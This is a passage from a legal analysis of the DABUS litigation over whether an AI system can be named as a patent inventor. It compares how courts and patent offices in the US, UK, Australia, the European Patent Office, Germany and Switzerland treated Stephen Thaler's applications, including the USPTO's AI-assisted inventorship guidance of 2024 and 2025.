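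Thaler argued, much as he had in Japan, that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure. The Federal Circuit called this speculative and found no basis for it in the Act or the record. It would not let a statute's general purpose override its clear words. The Tokyo District Court was more sympathetic to these concerns, but it also left them to the legislature.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to promote "the progress of science and useful arts" by granting patents. Thaler argued that excluding AI inventors works against this aim, and that courts should avoid reading a statute in a way that raises constitutional doubts. The court replied that the clause gives Congress a power, which Congress had used by passing the Patent Act. Thaler had not argued that limiting inventors to humans was unconstitutional, and the rule about avoiding constitutional doubts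 applies only when a statute is ambiguous. South Africa's DABUS patent did not help him because the South African office was not interpreting American law.

The court said that it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions that they make "with the assistance of AI".

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case, with supporting briefs from a group of Chicago patent attorneys, a Brooklyn legal clinic and four professors. The court declined on 24 April 2023, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*. The refusal left the Federal Circuit's decision in force as a precedent for the whole country, but it was not a ruling that the decision was right. The Supreme Court hears a case only if at least four of its nine justices vote to do so, and it usually gives no reasons for turning one down.

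### The 2024 guidance

The USPTO then had to tell its examiners what to do about people who invent with AI. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), issued on 13 February 2024 under an executive order of President Biden, borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. The test comes from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*. Each person must:

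1. contribute in some significant manner to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice (making it work),
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

The mention of reduction to practice is slightly misleading, because building what someone else has conceived is not enough to make someone an inventor. The office explained that the phrase covers unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where an inventor may have no definite idea of a compound until an experiment succeeds.

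Under the 2024 guidance, even a person working alone with an AI had to pass this test for every claim in the patent. Owning the AI, overseeing it, or simply giving it a problem was not enough, though writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. Someone who built or trained the AI with a specific problem in mind could sometimes qualify, and Thaler would have had to show roughly this to be named as the inventor himself.

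The office accepted that an AI system may perform acts that would make a human an inventor. It said the *Thaler* decisions followed from the wording of the statute and did not imply any limits on what AI can do, now or in the future.

### The 2025 guidance

The next administration withdrew all of this. The USPTO published its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* on 28 November 2025 (90 FR 54636). The office now reasons that the *Pannu* test is for deciding who counts as a joint inventor, and that an AI cannot be one because it is not a person. The test therefore does not apply when only one human was involved.

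Examiners are to treat AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and to ask only whether the human conceived the invention. Conception is complete when the inventor has a specific solution in mind, clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experimentation. A general goal or research plan is not enough. If several people worked on the invention, the *Pannu* test still determines which of them are joint inventors.

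Under either version, an application that names an AI as an inventor fails, and an applicant cannot rely on the date of an earlier foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI.

### A transaxle for a toy car

The office's staff illustrated the 2024 test with a transaxle, the part of a car that combines the gearbox and the axle. *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024) describes two engineers at a toy company, Ruth and Morgan, who ask a fictional AI system for an original transaxle design. The system produces one with a casing that splits along a vertical plane, and the engineers agree that it should work. They are not its inventors, because their prompt only restated the problem and recognising a good answer is not conception. Morgan would still not be an inventor after building the transaxle exactly as drawn, in ordinary steel.

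In a third scenario, the AI suggests splitting the casing horizontally. The engineers qualify as inventors because they experiment with the suggestion and arrive at a different design with a longer casing, and Morgan designs a new clip to hold the transmission.

The two versions are easier to compare if Morgan works alone, since the joint-inventor test would otherwise still apply between the two engineers. Suppose Morgan keeps the AI's horizontal design unchanged and adds only the clip. Under the 2024 test, the clip might well be a significant contribution to a claim that includes it, which would be enough. Under the 2025 test, Morgan must have conceived the whole claimed invention, and most of it came from the AI. The guidance allows inventors to use ideas from others, so Morgan could argue that adopting the AI's suggestion and combining it with the clip was conception. But read strictly,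 the 2025 test is harder to pass.

In the first scenario, Morgan has only a goal before typing the prompt, but after reading the AI's answer knows every feature of the transaxle and could describe it to anyone. It is unclear whether that counts as conception. The 2024 guidance cited a case in which a person who derived an invention from someone else, and appreciated it, had not conceived it. A court would probably reason in the same way about a design taken whole from an AI. But if the AI is only a tool, there is no "someone else", and the 2025 guidance does not explain how that affects conception. It has no worked examples, and the old ones are no longer on the office's website, as Rich and Borella (2025) found.

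The 2025 version is probably easier on applicants in practice. Both versions presume that the inventors named in an application are the real ones, but in 2024 the office also told examiners to check the evidence carefully and reject any claim to which no human had contributed significantly. The 2025 version omits those instructions. In *AI, Inventorship, and the USPTO's New Guidance*, the law firm Vorys expects that the office won't challenge inventorship as long as the application properly names a human. Morgan could therefore probably get a patent on the AI's unaltered design by signing as the inventor.

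### Criticism, and 2026

Some critics of the 2024 guidance feared that examiners would second-guess inventors who had merely used AI as a tool, according to Filewrapper's *USPTO's 2025 Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. Examiners would also depend on applicants to disclose what the AI had done, which gave applicants a reason to understate it. An essay excerpted in Briefly's *The USPTO's AI Inventorship Guidance* argued that the test was too loose, because US law requires complete human conception and a "significant contribution" is less than that. The withdrawal formally answered this objection but did little about disclosure, since an examiner who presumes that the named inventor is correct learns even less about the AI's role.

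IPKat's blog post *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor of* (2024) takes a more relaxed view, suggesting that almost any valuable AI-assisted invention would involve a significant human contribution. It predicts more trouble over ownership, between developers and users of AI models.

Rich and Borella see the 2025 version as a change of administration, not of law, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. Mike Mireles, who had found the *Pannu* test helpful, expects the new approach to make more AI-assisted inventions patentable (*USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI Assisted Inventions*, IP Finance Blog). That is likely at the patent office but less certain in court, because the guidance does not bind judges. Gatto (2025) warns in *USPTO's Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* that judges may find some of the resulting patents invalid.

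A competitor accused of infringing Morgan's patent could ask for the prompts and the AI's answers. Rich and Borella think the owner might then have to show that a human conceived every element of the claim. If Morgan had deliberately misstated who the inventor was, the court could refuse to enforce the patent at all. Rich and Borella advise inventors to write down or sketch their idea before they turn to an AI, and to keep the chat logs.

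The 2025 guidance seems to have stayed in place through 2026. In March, Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) treated it as current and called it a significant policy shift in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*. Uncertainty remains about both older and newer patents. In November, Atamewan (2026) argued in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that doubt about who invented something is a separate risk that buyers and investors should consider when they value AI-assisted inventions.

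### An express definition and an inference

The Federal Circuit could base its decision on the word "individual" in the US Patent Act's definition of "inventor". Japan's Patent Act does not define the term, so the Intellectual Property High Court inferred from the rest of the Act that an inventor must be human.

The American argument is shorter and harder to attack. In 2011, Congress was presumably not thinking about machines that invent, but the definition of "inventor" that Thaler had to satisfy includes the word "individual".

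The Japanese argument is longer, but it addresses who would own the patent, a question the American court could skip. If Congress changed "individual" to "individual or machine", Thaler could name DABUS as the inventor, but he would still need a way to obtain the patent himself. In the United States, the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, who can then transfer it. The USPTO said in 2024 that an AI has no rights to transfer, so the document meant to transfer DABUS's rights to Thaler would have given him nothing. Congress would therefore also have to decide who owns what a machine invents.

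## The United Kingdom, 2020 to 2023, and the Australian judgment that went the other way

Unlike the Federal Circuit, British courts had to consider who would own a machine's invention, because the Patents Act 1977 lists who can receive a patent and Thaler had to show that he qualified. He lost at the UK Intellectual Property Office in December 2019, in the High Court in September 2020, in the Court of Appeal a year later and in the Supreme Court on 20 December 2023. But one of the three Court of Appeal judges would have let his applications proceed, and a judge in Australia went further and accepted that an AI can be an inventor.

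### Sections 7 and 13 of the Patents Act

Anyone may apply for a British patent. Section 7(2) is stricter about who can receive one, and allows only:

- the inventor or joint inventors, under paragraph (a)
- in preference to them, anyone who already owned the whole of the property in the invention at the time of its making, through a statute, another rule of law, a treaty or an earlier agreement with the inventor, under paragraph (b)
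- the successors in title of any of these people, under paragraph (c)

The list closes with the words "and to no other person". Section 7(3) then defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention".

If an engineer at a packaging company devises a carton seal as part of the job, the company normally qualifies under paragraph (b), because section 39 gives employers the inventions that employees make in the course of their duties. A firm that later bought the company's rights would qualify under paragraph (c).

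Section 13 requires the applicant to file, within 16 months, a statement identifying "the person or persons whom he believes to be the inventor". An applicant who is not the inventor must also state where their right to the patent comes from. If the applicant does not meet these requirements, the office treats the application as withdrawn.

Thaler named DABUS as the inventor and said that his right came from owning DABUS. When the office objected, he filed an amended form stating that he could not identify any person as the inventor, because DABUS alone had conceived the invention.

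### Can a machine be a "deviser"?

The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) answered three questions, in a judgment that Lord Kitchin wrote for all five judges. On the first, whether "inventor" covers a machine, the court held that an inventor must be a natural person. It gave "deviser" its ordinary meaning, a person who devises something, and relied on a 2007 House of Lords decision that described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. It also cited other parts of the Act that assume a human inventor, such as the inventor's right to be named and the rules on people who learn of an invention from the inventor in confidence.

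The definition is of limited help because it replaces "inventor" with "deviser", which leaves much the same question open. From the seventeenth century, English law granted patents to the "true and first inventor", which included someone who merely brought an invention into the country from abroad. As Lord Justice Birss explained in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller General of Patents Trade Marks and Designs* (2021), Parliament chose the words "actual deviser" to exclude importers. That purpose had nothing to do with machines, and the 2007 decision concerned a dispute between people.

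Section 7(2) is better evidence. The other two groups on the list either got their rights from the inventor or hold them in the inventor's place, which makes little sense if the inventor cannot have rights. Every British judge who considered the first question decided it against Thaler, including the one who would have allowed his appeal.

The High Court judge had thought that the test for inventive step implied a human inventor, because it refers to what is obvious to a skilled person. That view favoured the patent office, but two of the appeal judges disagreed, because the skilled person is imaginary and the test applies to the invention regardless of what went on in anybody's mind. Their reasoning is also a good answer to the Tokyo District Court, which later treated the same test as a difficulty for AI inventions.

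### The cow and the calf

The second question was whether Thaler could get the patents because he owned DABUS. He relied on paragraph (b), and said that the "rule of law" in his favour was accession. Under this old common-law doctrine, which has Roman roots, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. A farmer who owns a cow owns its calf, and Thaler claimed DABUS's inventions in the same way. (His argument about "fruits" in Japan was the same idea under the Civil Code.)

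The UK Supreme Court found two problems with the accession argument. First, it depended on DABUS being an inventor, which the court had already rejected. Second, accession applies only to tangible property produced by other tangible property, and a concept for a new container is not tangible.

Lord Justice Arnold had explained the second point more fully in the Court of Appeal. A farmer with a cow in a shed can usually keep other people away from its calf too. But any number of people can use an idea at once, so nobody can have exclusive possession of it, even by locking up the machine that produced it. He also discussed a photograph taken on a borrowed camera. The copyright can belong to the photographer, but the camera's owner gets none.

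Thaler's lawyers could not cite a case in which accession had applied to something intangible. During the hearing, Birss suggested the legend of St Columba, who copied an abbot's psalter. The king ruled for the abbot, saying "to every cow her calf, and accordingly to every book its copy". Arnold replied that the king was only drawing an analogy, and not a very good one, because copyright belongs to the author of a text, not the owner of the parchment.

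Birss's other, more persuasive example is a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads DABUS's design and patents it. Thaler could sue for breach of confidence, and Birss thought it would be odd if a court could uphold that claim but not find that Thaler had a better right to the patent than the burglar. He saw no insurmountable barrier to a court recognising a rule in Thaler's favour.

The example shows that Thaler deserves some protection against a thief. But the law of confidence already provides that protection, and binds only the burglar and others who owe Thaler a duty to keep the secret. A patent would bind everyone, and it does not follow from the burglar's wrongdoing that Thaler should have that much power.

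### The withdrawn applications

The third question was whether the office could treat the applications as withdrawn. The office does not investigate who made an invention, and the UK Supreme Court accepted that the requirements of section 13 are deliberately light, so that nobody loses a patent over an honest mistake. But the office can reject a statement that is defective on its face. For example, if C claims the right to a patent but relies on a transfer from A to B, the office can see without investigating that C has not explained how they got that right.

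The court put Thaler's forms in this category. He was sure who the inventor was and had made no mistake about the facts, but he named something that could not legally be an inventor and claimed a right that owning a machine does not give. The office could therefore accept everything he said about DABUS and still treat the applications as withdrawn.

### Lord Justice Birss's dissent

The Court of Appeal had split on this third question. According to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Defeated Again* (2021), the two patent specialists on the panel disagreed, and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing cast the deciding vote, siding with Arnold.

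Birss thought the case was about how the office should process applications, and he complained that the lawyers had let the glamour of AI distract them. His dissent starts with the history of section 13. Under the 1949 Act, an applicant who had acquired the right from an inventor had to name the inventor and file their written assent. In 1970 the Banks Committee, which reviewed the patent system, heard that employers often could not tell whose assent they needed, and noted that the office could not check the answers. The committee recommended that applicants should only have to name the people they believed to be the inventors, and Parliament largely adopted this in 1977.

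Birss concluded that section 13 requires only an honest belief. Thaler honestly believed that no human had made the invention, so the office had no name to print. He had also said where he thought his right came from, and the office did not have to decide whether he was correct. Under the Act, only a person who claims the patent for themselves can dispute someone's entitlement to it. Birss admitted that Thaler's claim might therefore never be tested, but he considered this a deliberate feature of the Act.

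Arnold and Laing accepted much of the history, but Laing saw a significant difference between failing to identify the inventor and asserting that the inventor is not a person. Thaler's own forms showed that his application fell outside section 7. Arnold called Thaler's answer "a legal impossibility".

The majority's view seems right, mainly because of the second half of Thaler's statement. The office had accepted that he owned DABUS, so whether ownership gave him a right to a patent was purely a question of law, with nothing to investigate. Still, the dissent deserved a fuller reply from the UK Supreme Court, which said that nothing in the history changed its reading of the Act but did not discuss the details. The court also summarised Birss as finding that Thaler had identified DABUS as the "person" he believed to be the inventor, although Birss had written that the statement identified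 no person. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys had intervened in support of Birss's reasoning.

Thaler later argued in the Tokyo District Court that an applicant can leave the inventor's name blank if there is no inventor, which is close to Birss's argument. It had a better chance in Britain, where an examiner cannot refuse a patent on the ground that the applicant is not entitled to it. If the British office had accepted Thaler's forms, he could well have obtained patents. In Japan, an examiner could still have refused his application later, because lack of the right to be granted a patent is a ground for refusal.

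### What the British courts assumed about DABUS

The Supreme Court interpreted the 1977 Act as it stands. It did not decide whether the law should protect what machines produce by themselves, or whether Parliament should widen the meaning of "inventor".

The court also did not decide whether DABUS had produced the inventions. Nobody had ever investigated this, because the office had not questioned Thaler's account and, in the court's view, could not do so. The judges assumed that DABUS had produced them, but called its output a "technical advance" to avoid prejudging whether it was an "invention". Later in the judgment, however, they said that "the invention" in paragraph (b) must mean one devised by a person. This resembles the Japanese High Court's conclusion that only inventions with human inventors can receive patents.

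The court also remarked that Thaler had never claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". If he had, it said, the outcome "might well have been different". That case was not before the court, and the remark does not mean that running an AI makes someone an inventor. Thaler would still have had to come up with the inventive concept himself.

Thaler would probably have had little trouble in practice if he had named himself as the inventor. Birss was sure that the office would have accepted Thaler's word. The office's barrister told the Court of Appeal that a patent obtained by such a false statement would probably stand, because it was hard to imagine who would be entitled to challenge it. British law therefore has much the same gap that Thaler complained of in Japan.

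### Justice Beach accepts an AI inventor

Australia is a useful test of whether courts had to read "inventor" as human. Like Japan's patent law, its Patents Act 1990 does not define the word, a difference from British law that IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) points out. Thaler used the same international application in Australia as in Japan. An Australian regulation required him to name the inventor, and he named DABUS. In February 2021, the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that the application had lapsed.

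Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set that decision aside on 30 July 2021 in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and that such nouns can describe either a person or a thing. "Computer", for example, once meant a person who did calculations. In his view, dictionaries define an inventor as a person because until recently nothing else could invent.

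He then read "inventor" in light of the Act's stated object of promoting economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the spread of technology. He reasoned that accepting AI inventors would encourage people to build inventive machines and publish the results. On the Commissioner's view, an otherwise patentable invention would go unprotected merely because no human had made it. The judge found nothing in the Act that required that outcome.

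Beach agreed that only a person could own a patent, but he called it a fallacy to infer that only a person could be an inventor. The rules on employee inventions show that he was right as a matter of logic.

His difficulty was to find a route from DABUS to Thaler. Section 15(1) of the Australian Act allows a patent only for a person who:

- is the inventor
- would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them once it was granted
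- derives title from the inventor, or from a person with such an entitlement
- is the legal representative of a dead person in one of these positions

Beach thought Thaler could at least arguably "derive title" from DABUS because he owned the machine and had obtained the invention from it, much as a farmer owns crops and the young of animals. He thought this was possible even though DABUS had never held any title, a reading that stretches the phrase a long way. He did not have to decide the point finally because a grant was still years off, but without some such route Thaler could have named DABUS as the inventor and still been unable to get a patent.

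Beach paid far more attention to the machine's abilities than any of the British judges. He wrote several pages on neural networks, DABUS and the use of AI in drug research to show why a narrow idea of an inventor was out of date. By his account, people first trained DABUS on basic concepts, then approved or rejected the notions it generated, and finally let it run freely. He called it "semi-autonomous", a more modest label than Thaler's.

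The appeal court later noted that most of this material was not in evidence, and Beach accepted Thaler's description only for the purposes of the case. The training history could also either support or weaken the claim that DABUS invented the container. If people chose which early ideas DABUS should keep, a court might want to know how far those choices shaped the container.

### The reversal

On 13 April 2022, five judges sitting as the Full Court (the appeal bench) of the Federal Court of Australia overturned the decision in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). They held that each category in section 15(1) depends on the inventor in the first one, that this inventor must be a natural person, and that something without a legal identity cannot assign anything. A person's rights in DABUS's output were therefore irrelevant.

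The judges read the history of patent law since the Statute of Monopolies of 1624 as rewarding human ingenuity, and took this as support. That history is fairly weak evidence about machines, and the judges acknowledged that none of the earlier cases had raised the question. Their reading of section 15(1) is more persuasive because it gives "inventor" the same meaning throughout and leaves no need to explain how anyone can derive title from something that never had any.

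They also criticised Beach's method, saying that a court should not start from a policy it finds desirable and then treat that policy as the statute's purpose. An aim as general as promoting innovation does not show which inventions Parliament wanted to protect, and the Act's stated object also includes balancing the interests of producers, owners, users and the public.

The Full Court said that the debate about AI had "clouded" a prosaic question of interpretation, so DABUS's abilities played almost no part in its answer. But it did not accept that its ruling made every invention devised by an AI system unpatentable. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but the judges pointed out that who counts as an inventor is a question of law. Nobody had explored whether the application had a human inventor. If someone had, the court might have had to consider whether it mattered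 that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in DABUS's source code, and that he maintained the system and paid for it.

Those agreed facts also hurt Thaler when he tried to take the case to the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. Three judges refused permission on 11 November 2022. According to Dunlop's *High Court denies special leave in AI inventorship case*, Justice Gordon said the case was not "the appropriate vehicle" for the question of principle, which leaves the court free to consider that question in another case. Mondaq's *High Court powers down DABUS patent prospects in Australia* quotes Justice Edelman on a "significant hole" he saw in the operation of the Act, because there could be an invention but no inventor.

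According to Patentology (2022), the judges seemed open to finding a human inventor in such a case, or even to allowing a patent for an invention with no inventor, but the agreed facts gave them no basis for considering either. Thaler presumably wanted a clean test of the law, but by removing the factual questions he made the case less suitable for the court that could have changed the law.

South Africa's grant of 2021 adds no support for Beach's reading, because the patent office there checks only form.

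So the word "inventor" did not by itself require a human, at least where the statute left it undefined. The rules on who can receive a patent were much harder for Thaler to satisfy. Beach had to fit him into one of the Australian categories, but five judges agreed that he fit none of them.

### A closed list and an inferred one

Section 7(2) of the British Act allows a patent to be granted to three groups "and to no other person". Japan's Patent Act has no such list, so the Intellectual Property High Court had to infer a limit from Articles 29(1) and 35(3). Thaler could therefore argue in Japan that the Act's silence allowed other claims to a patent, an argument the British wording rules out.

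In one respect, though, the British list is more open than the Japanese one. Paragraph (b) recognises owners under any "rule of law", including rules from outside the Patents Act, so the British courts had to examine the doctrine that the owner of a cow also owns its calves. The Japanese High Court accepted no source for the right outside the Patent Act. But the UK Supreme Court limited paragraph (b) to inventions devised by a person, so a new rule giving people whatever their machines produce would probably not be enough in Britain either, unless Parliament also amended the Patents Act.

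## Europe, 2021 to 2026: the European Patent Office, Germany and Switzerland

An applicant can seek patents in Europe through each country's patent office or through the European Patent Office (EPO), which examines one application on behalf of all members of the European Patent Convention. Thaler did both. The EPO refused him in 2021 and again in 2026. Courts in Germany and Switzerland also ruled that DABUS could not be the inventor, but they let his applications go ahead with Thaler named as the inventor instead.

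### Two requests to the European Patent Office

Thaler applied to the EPO for patents on the container and the lamp in the autumn of 2018 and left out the inventor's name. When the EPO asked for one, he named DABUS and said he had acquired the right to the patent as its employer. Nine days later he changed his claimed status from employer to "successor in title", meaning someone who has taken over a right from an earlier holder. The department that checks formalities refused both applications in January 2020, and the Legal Board of Appeal dismissed his appeal over the container on 21 December 2021.

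The Board's reasons, given in the EPO's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), depend on two articles of the Convention. Article 60(1) gives the right to a European patent to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title. The first sentence of Article 81 requires every application to name the inventor. The second requires an applicant who is not the inventor to also state the origin of the right to the patent.

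The Board rejected Thaler's main request, which named DABUS as the inventor, under the first sentence of Article 81, because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. It cited two dictionaries to show that this is the ordinary meaning of "inventor", and noted that Article 60(1) gives the inventor a right, which a machine cannot hold. Thaler also argued that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The Board found no such right in the Convention, since inventors can ask the office not to publish their names.

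His auxiliary request, a fallback in case the main one failed, named no inventor. Thaler stated on the form that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously and that he had the right to the patent as "the owner and creator of DABUS". The Board accepted that the first sentence of Article 81, which exists for the benefit of inventors, arguably does not apply when there is no human inventor to identify. But the second sentence still applied because Thaler was not claiming to be the inventor, so his explanation of how he got the right had to fit Article 60(1). It did not, because a successor takes over a right that somebody else had first, and DABUS had never had one.

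Thaler objected that the office should not judge his statement, since the Convention bars it from verifying who the inventor is. The Board replied that the office assumes the applicant's statement is true and checks only whether it describes a situation that Article 60(1) covers. If a packaging company writes that it employs the engineer who invented its carton seal, for example, the office does not ask to see the contract. Thaler's statement failed because, even if true, it did not describe a situation covered by the article.

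The Board was willing to let Thaler leave the inventor's name off the form, but he still lost because he could not say whose right he had taken over. The decision shows more clearly than most of the others that the name was not his main problem.

### "How the invention was made"

Thaler argued that Article 52(1), which makes inventions patentable if they are new, inventive and industrially useful, includes inventions no human made. The EPO's Board agreed, though this helped him much less than it might seem. Its decision said that how an invention was made "apparently plays no role in the European patent system". Even the Convention's morality clause is about how people would exploit an invention, not what the inventor did to arrive at it.

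The Board made this remark while setting out a possible objection to its own conclusion. It recognized that if an AI's inventions are patentable under Article 52 but nobody has a right to them under Article 60, nobody can patent them. The Board left lawmakers to decide whether that was a real problem.

The remark could not help Thaler much in Tokyo either, because Japan's Intellectual Property High Court found that there was no right to a patent even if an "invention" does not need a human maker.

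The Board also said it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a machine from naming himself as the inventor. It did not go as far as saying that owners qualify, but Thaler relied on the remark when he returned to the EPO.

### Four versions of the German form

Thaler filed a German application for the container in October 2019. The German patent office refused it because the form named DABUS as the inventor. On appeal, he offered four versions, in order of preference.

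| Inventor named | What the papers would add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DABUS, care of Thaler | Nothing | Refused |
| Nobody | Nothing | Refused |
| Thaler | A sentence in the description saying that DABUS created the invention | Refused |
| Thaler | Words on the form saying that he caused DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted |

In *FOOD CONTAINER* (2021), the Federal Patent Court (Bundespatentgericht) accepted only the last of the four versions. It saw the duty to name the inventor as a way of honouring the inventor, and an AI has no honour to recognise. The president of the patent office appealed against the acceptance, and Thaler appealed against the refusal of the other three versions. On 11 June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for patent cases, dismissed both appeals.

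It rejected DABUS because an inventor must be able to hold rights, a reason also given in other countries. Being an inventor is partly a matter of fact, but it also brings rights, including the right to the patent.

The last two versions are harder to tell apart because both name Thaler and mention DABUS. The court required the inventor to be named clearly and consistently. A statement that DABUS "created" the invention leaves the reader unsure whether DABUS was Thaler's tool or the real inventor. In the accepted version, "Stephen L. Thaler, PhD, who caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention", Thaler acts, using DABUS as a tool. The court considered the added clause about DABUS legally irrelevant, so the office could ignore it.

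It did not find that Thaler was the inventor. The office does not check this while it processes an application. Somebody who claims to be the true inventor can sue separately, though nobody could bring such a claim if no human had contributed.

Klos (2024), in *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions*, called the ruling a success for Thaler. It was a success for anyone who wants a patent on something an AI helped to find, but less of one for the campaign that had named DABUS as inventor on the grounds that people should not take credit for inventing they had not done. Thaler also had no patent yet and had not asked the German office to examine the container.

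### How little a person has to do

The Federal Court of Justice held that a person who uses AI counts as the inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success. The contribution does not have to be inventive by itself. German courts exclude only contributions that made no difference to the solution and those made on another person's instructions.

That is a low standard. The court listed things a person might do: make, own or possess the system, specially program or train it, start the search that produced the solution, or check the results and choose among them. It declined to decide which of these would be enough. It needed only to find that a lawyer can assess such contributions and identify an inventor among the people who made them.

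In the drug example, the chemist who tests a dozen molecules and asks the model for more stable ones would qualify as an inventor in Germany without much difficulty. A chemist who typed one sentence and took the first molecule might also qualify, if starting the search is enough. In Japan, Maeda would say the second chemist had not invented anything.

### What the German ruling assumes about AI

The court also stated that, according to current scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. No other DABUS ruling relies as heavily on a view of what AI can do. The court had thin support for this view, citing three law journal articles and a 2019 study of inventorship, and it did not examine how DABUS had produced the container.

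Suppose the statement were false, and somebody brought the court a machine that found problems and solved them with no human involvement at all. The refusal to name an AI would survive, because it depends on the inventor's ability to hold rights. So would the acceptance of the final version of the form, since the office does not check whether the named person did enough. (The applicant would be making a false statement, which German law forbids, but the office would have no easy way of knowing.)

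The court refused to let Thaler name nobody, mainly because an applicant can always find a human to name and can reasonably be expected to do so. It gave the same answer when Thaler complained that the law forced him to be untruthful, and when it considered whether Germany's constitutional protection of property required a different reading. The refusal would be harder to defend if the machine were truly independent, because an honest applicant would have nobody to name and would have to give up the patent.

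Even then the court might well have refused, because the statute requires an inventor's name and, under an older German ruling, the rights to an invention can arise only in natural persons. So the court's view of AI probably did not decide who could get a patent, but it did support the court's claim that the law treats people like Thaler fairly.

The statement is also almost trivially true, since people build every AI system. But under the court's own test, an inventor must do more than preparatory work.

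If an engineer at a packaging company asks a general-purpose model for a better carton seal and it returns a finished design, it is not obvious that either the engineer or the model's developers contributed significantly to that seal. The developers prepared the model without thinking about cartons, and the engineer influenced it only by typing one line. The court could resolve such cases by holding that building, owning or starting the machine is enough, but it left those questions open. These cases will become more common as AI gets better at working from short requests.

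### Switzerland looks for something Thaler did

Thaler's Swiss application came from the same international filing as his Japanese one and similarly named DABUS as the inventor, with a note that an AI had generated the invention autonomously. The Swiss patent office refused it in March 2024. On 26 June 2025, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025) allowed part of his appeal.

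Thaler asked for the Swiss application to name DABUS as the inventor, or failing that no one, or failing that himself. The court rejected the first two requests. The Swiss rules require the inventor's first name, surname and place of residence, which only a human being has. The judges agreed that an old statute should be read in light of modern technology. But they held that the inventor's name could not be left blank, because the Act expressly requires the applicant to provide it.

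Thaler argued that he should be named as the inventor because he owned DABUS. The court accepted him as the inventor but rejected this argument, since paying for the means of inventing does not make anyone an inventor. It looked instead for something he had done himself, and after a hearing in October 2024 it asked him for evidence of how DABUS had come to produce the invention. The Japanese, British and American courts had not asked for such evidence.

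Thaler answered that DABUS had found its solutions without his setting it any problem. The patent office called this technically impossible and doubted the science in the paper he relied on, but it could not say what human help DABUS would have needed. The court found Thaler's account questionable, because the common view in the literature it cited was that AI could not yet identify and solve problems without people, but it left the question open.

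The court could do so because nobody disputed that Thaler had helped to supply DABUS with data and train it, and had sent its output to his patent lawyers. From this last step, the court concluded that he had recognised the output as a patentable invention. Most of the scholars it had consulted thought that the person who recognises this is the inventor. The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), accordingly describes an inventor as someone who contributes substantially to the AI's work, recognises the result as patentable and applies for the patent.

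This was a generous reading of the evidence. Thaler stated in his declaration that the system had turned its ideas into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". A person can forward a text to a lawyer without judging its contents, and in his filings elsewhere Thaler insisted that DABUS itself had recognized the novelty.

The Swiss rule depends less on the limits of AI than the German one does. A machine could conduct its whole search alone and there might still be a human inventor, provided that someone had trained it and someone recognized the value of the result. The court reasoned that what matters in patent law is the result, not how it was reached, and that patent law already protects accidental discoveries.

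In an early passage on procedure in its judgment, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht agreed with the patent office that the deadline for naming an inventor had passed long before Thaler offered his own name, and that it was too late for a change. The court later ordered the office to continue the examination with Thaler as the inventor, without explaining how this was consistent with the earlier passage.

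The court counted the outcome as one sixth of a victory because Thaler had won only on his third choice, so he had to pay 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in court costs. The ruling could be appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, but in February 2026 the EPO was still citing it as an example of a court approving Thaler as the inventor.

### Back at the European Patent Office in 2026

Thaler had meanwhile tried again at the EPO with a divisional application for the container. A divisional application is split off from an earlier one and keeps its filing date. A Technical Board of Appeal ruled against him on 5 February 2026 in *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026).

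The Board first took a position close to the German one. It said applicants can name a human inventor for an invention they developed with AI, because using an AI "also requires some human input or influence". It added that otherwise nobody could patent such inventions, although Article 52 does not exclude them. This second argument is weak, because the 2021 Board had noticed the same gap and accepted it, and an inconvenient gap does not show that a human contributed to the invention.

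All five of Thaler's requests named him as the inventor, and all failed. The first three came with a document saying that DABUS had "conceived" the invention and had identified what was new about it, which the Board regarded as the core of an inventor's work. The Board could not tell whether Thaler was naming himself or the machine. England's High Court, in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), had already found much the same papers "obviously defective". It accepted, however, that an applicant who did not mention the AI would have met no objection.

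The fourth request repeated, in German, the wording that had succeeded in Germany. The Board said that the EPO's form was meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor, so the added words left it unclear whether DABUS was also an inventor. The German form, however, also covers applicants who made the invention themselves, and Thaler had stated on it that the inventor was the applicant.

That distinction is fairly thin, because the sentence describes DABUS as something Thaler used, whichever form it is on. But he could easily have avoided the problem by giving only his own name, and the EPO's examiners twice invited him to file a new request during the examination. He declined both times. When he offered his name alone, as the fifth request in January 2026, the Board refused to consider it because it came too late.

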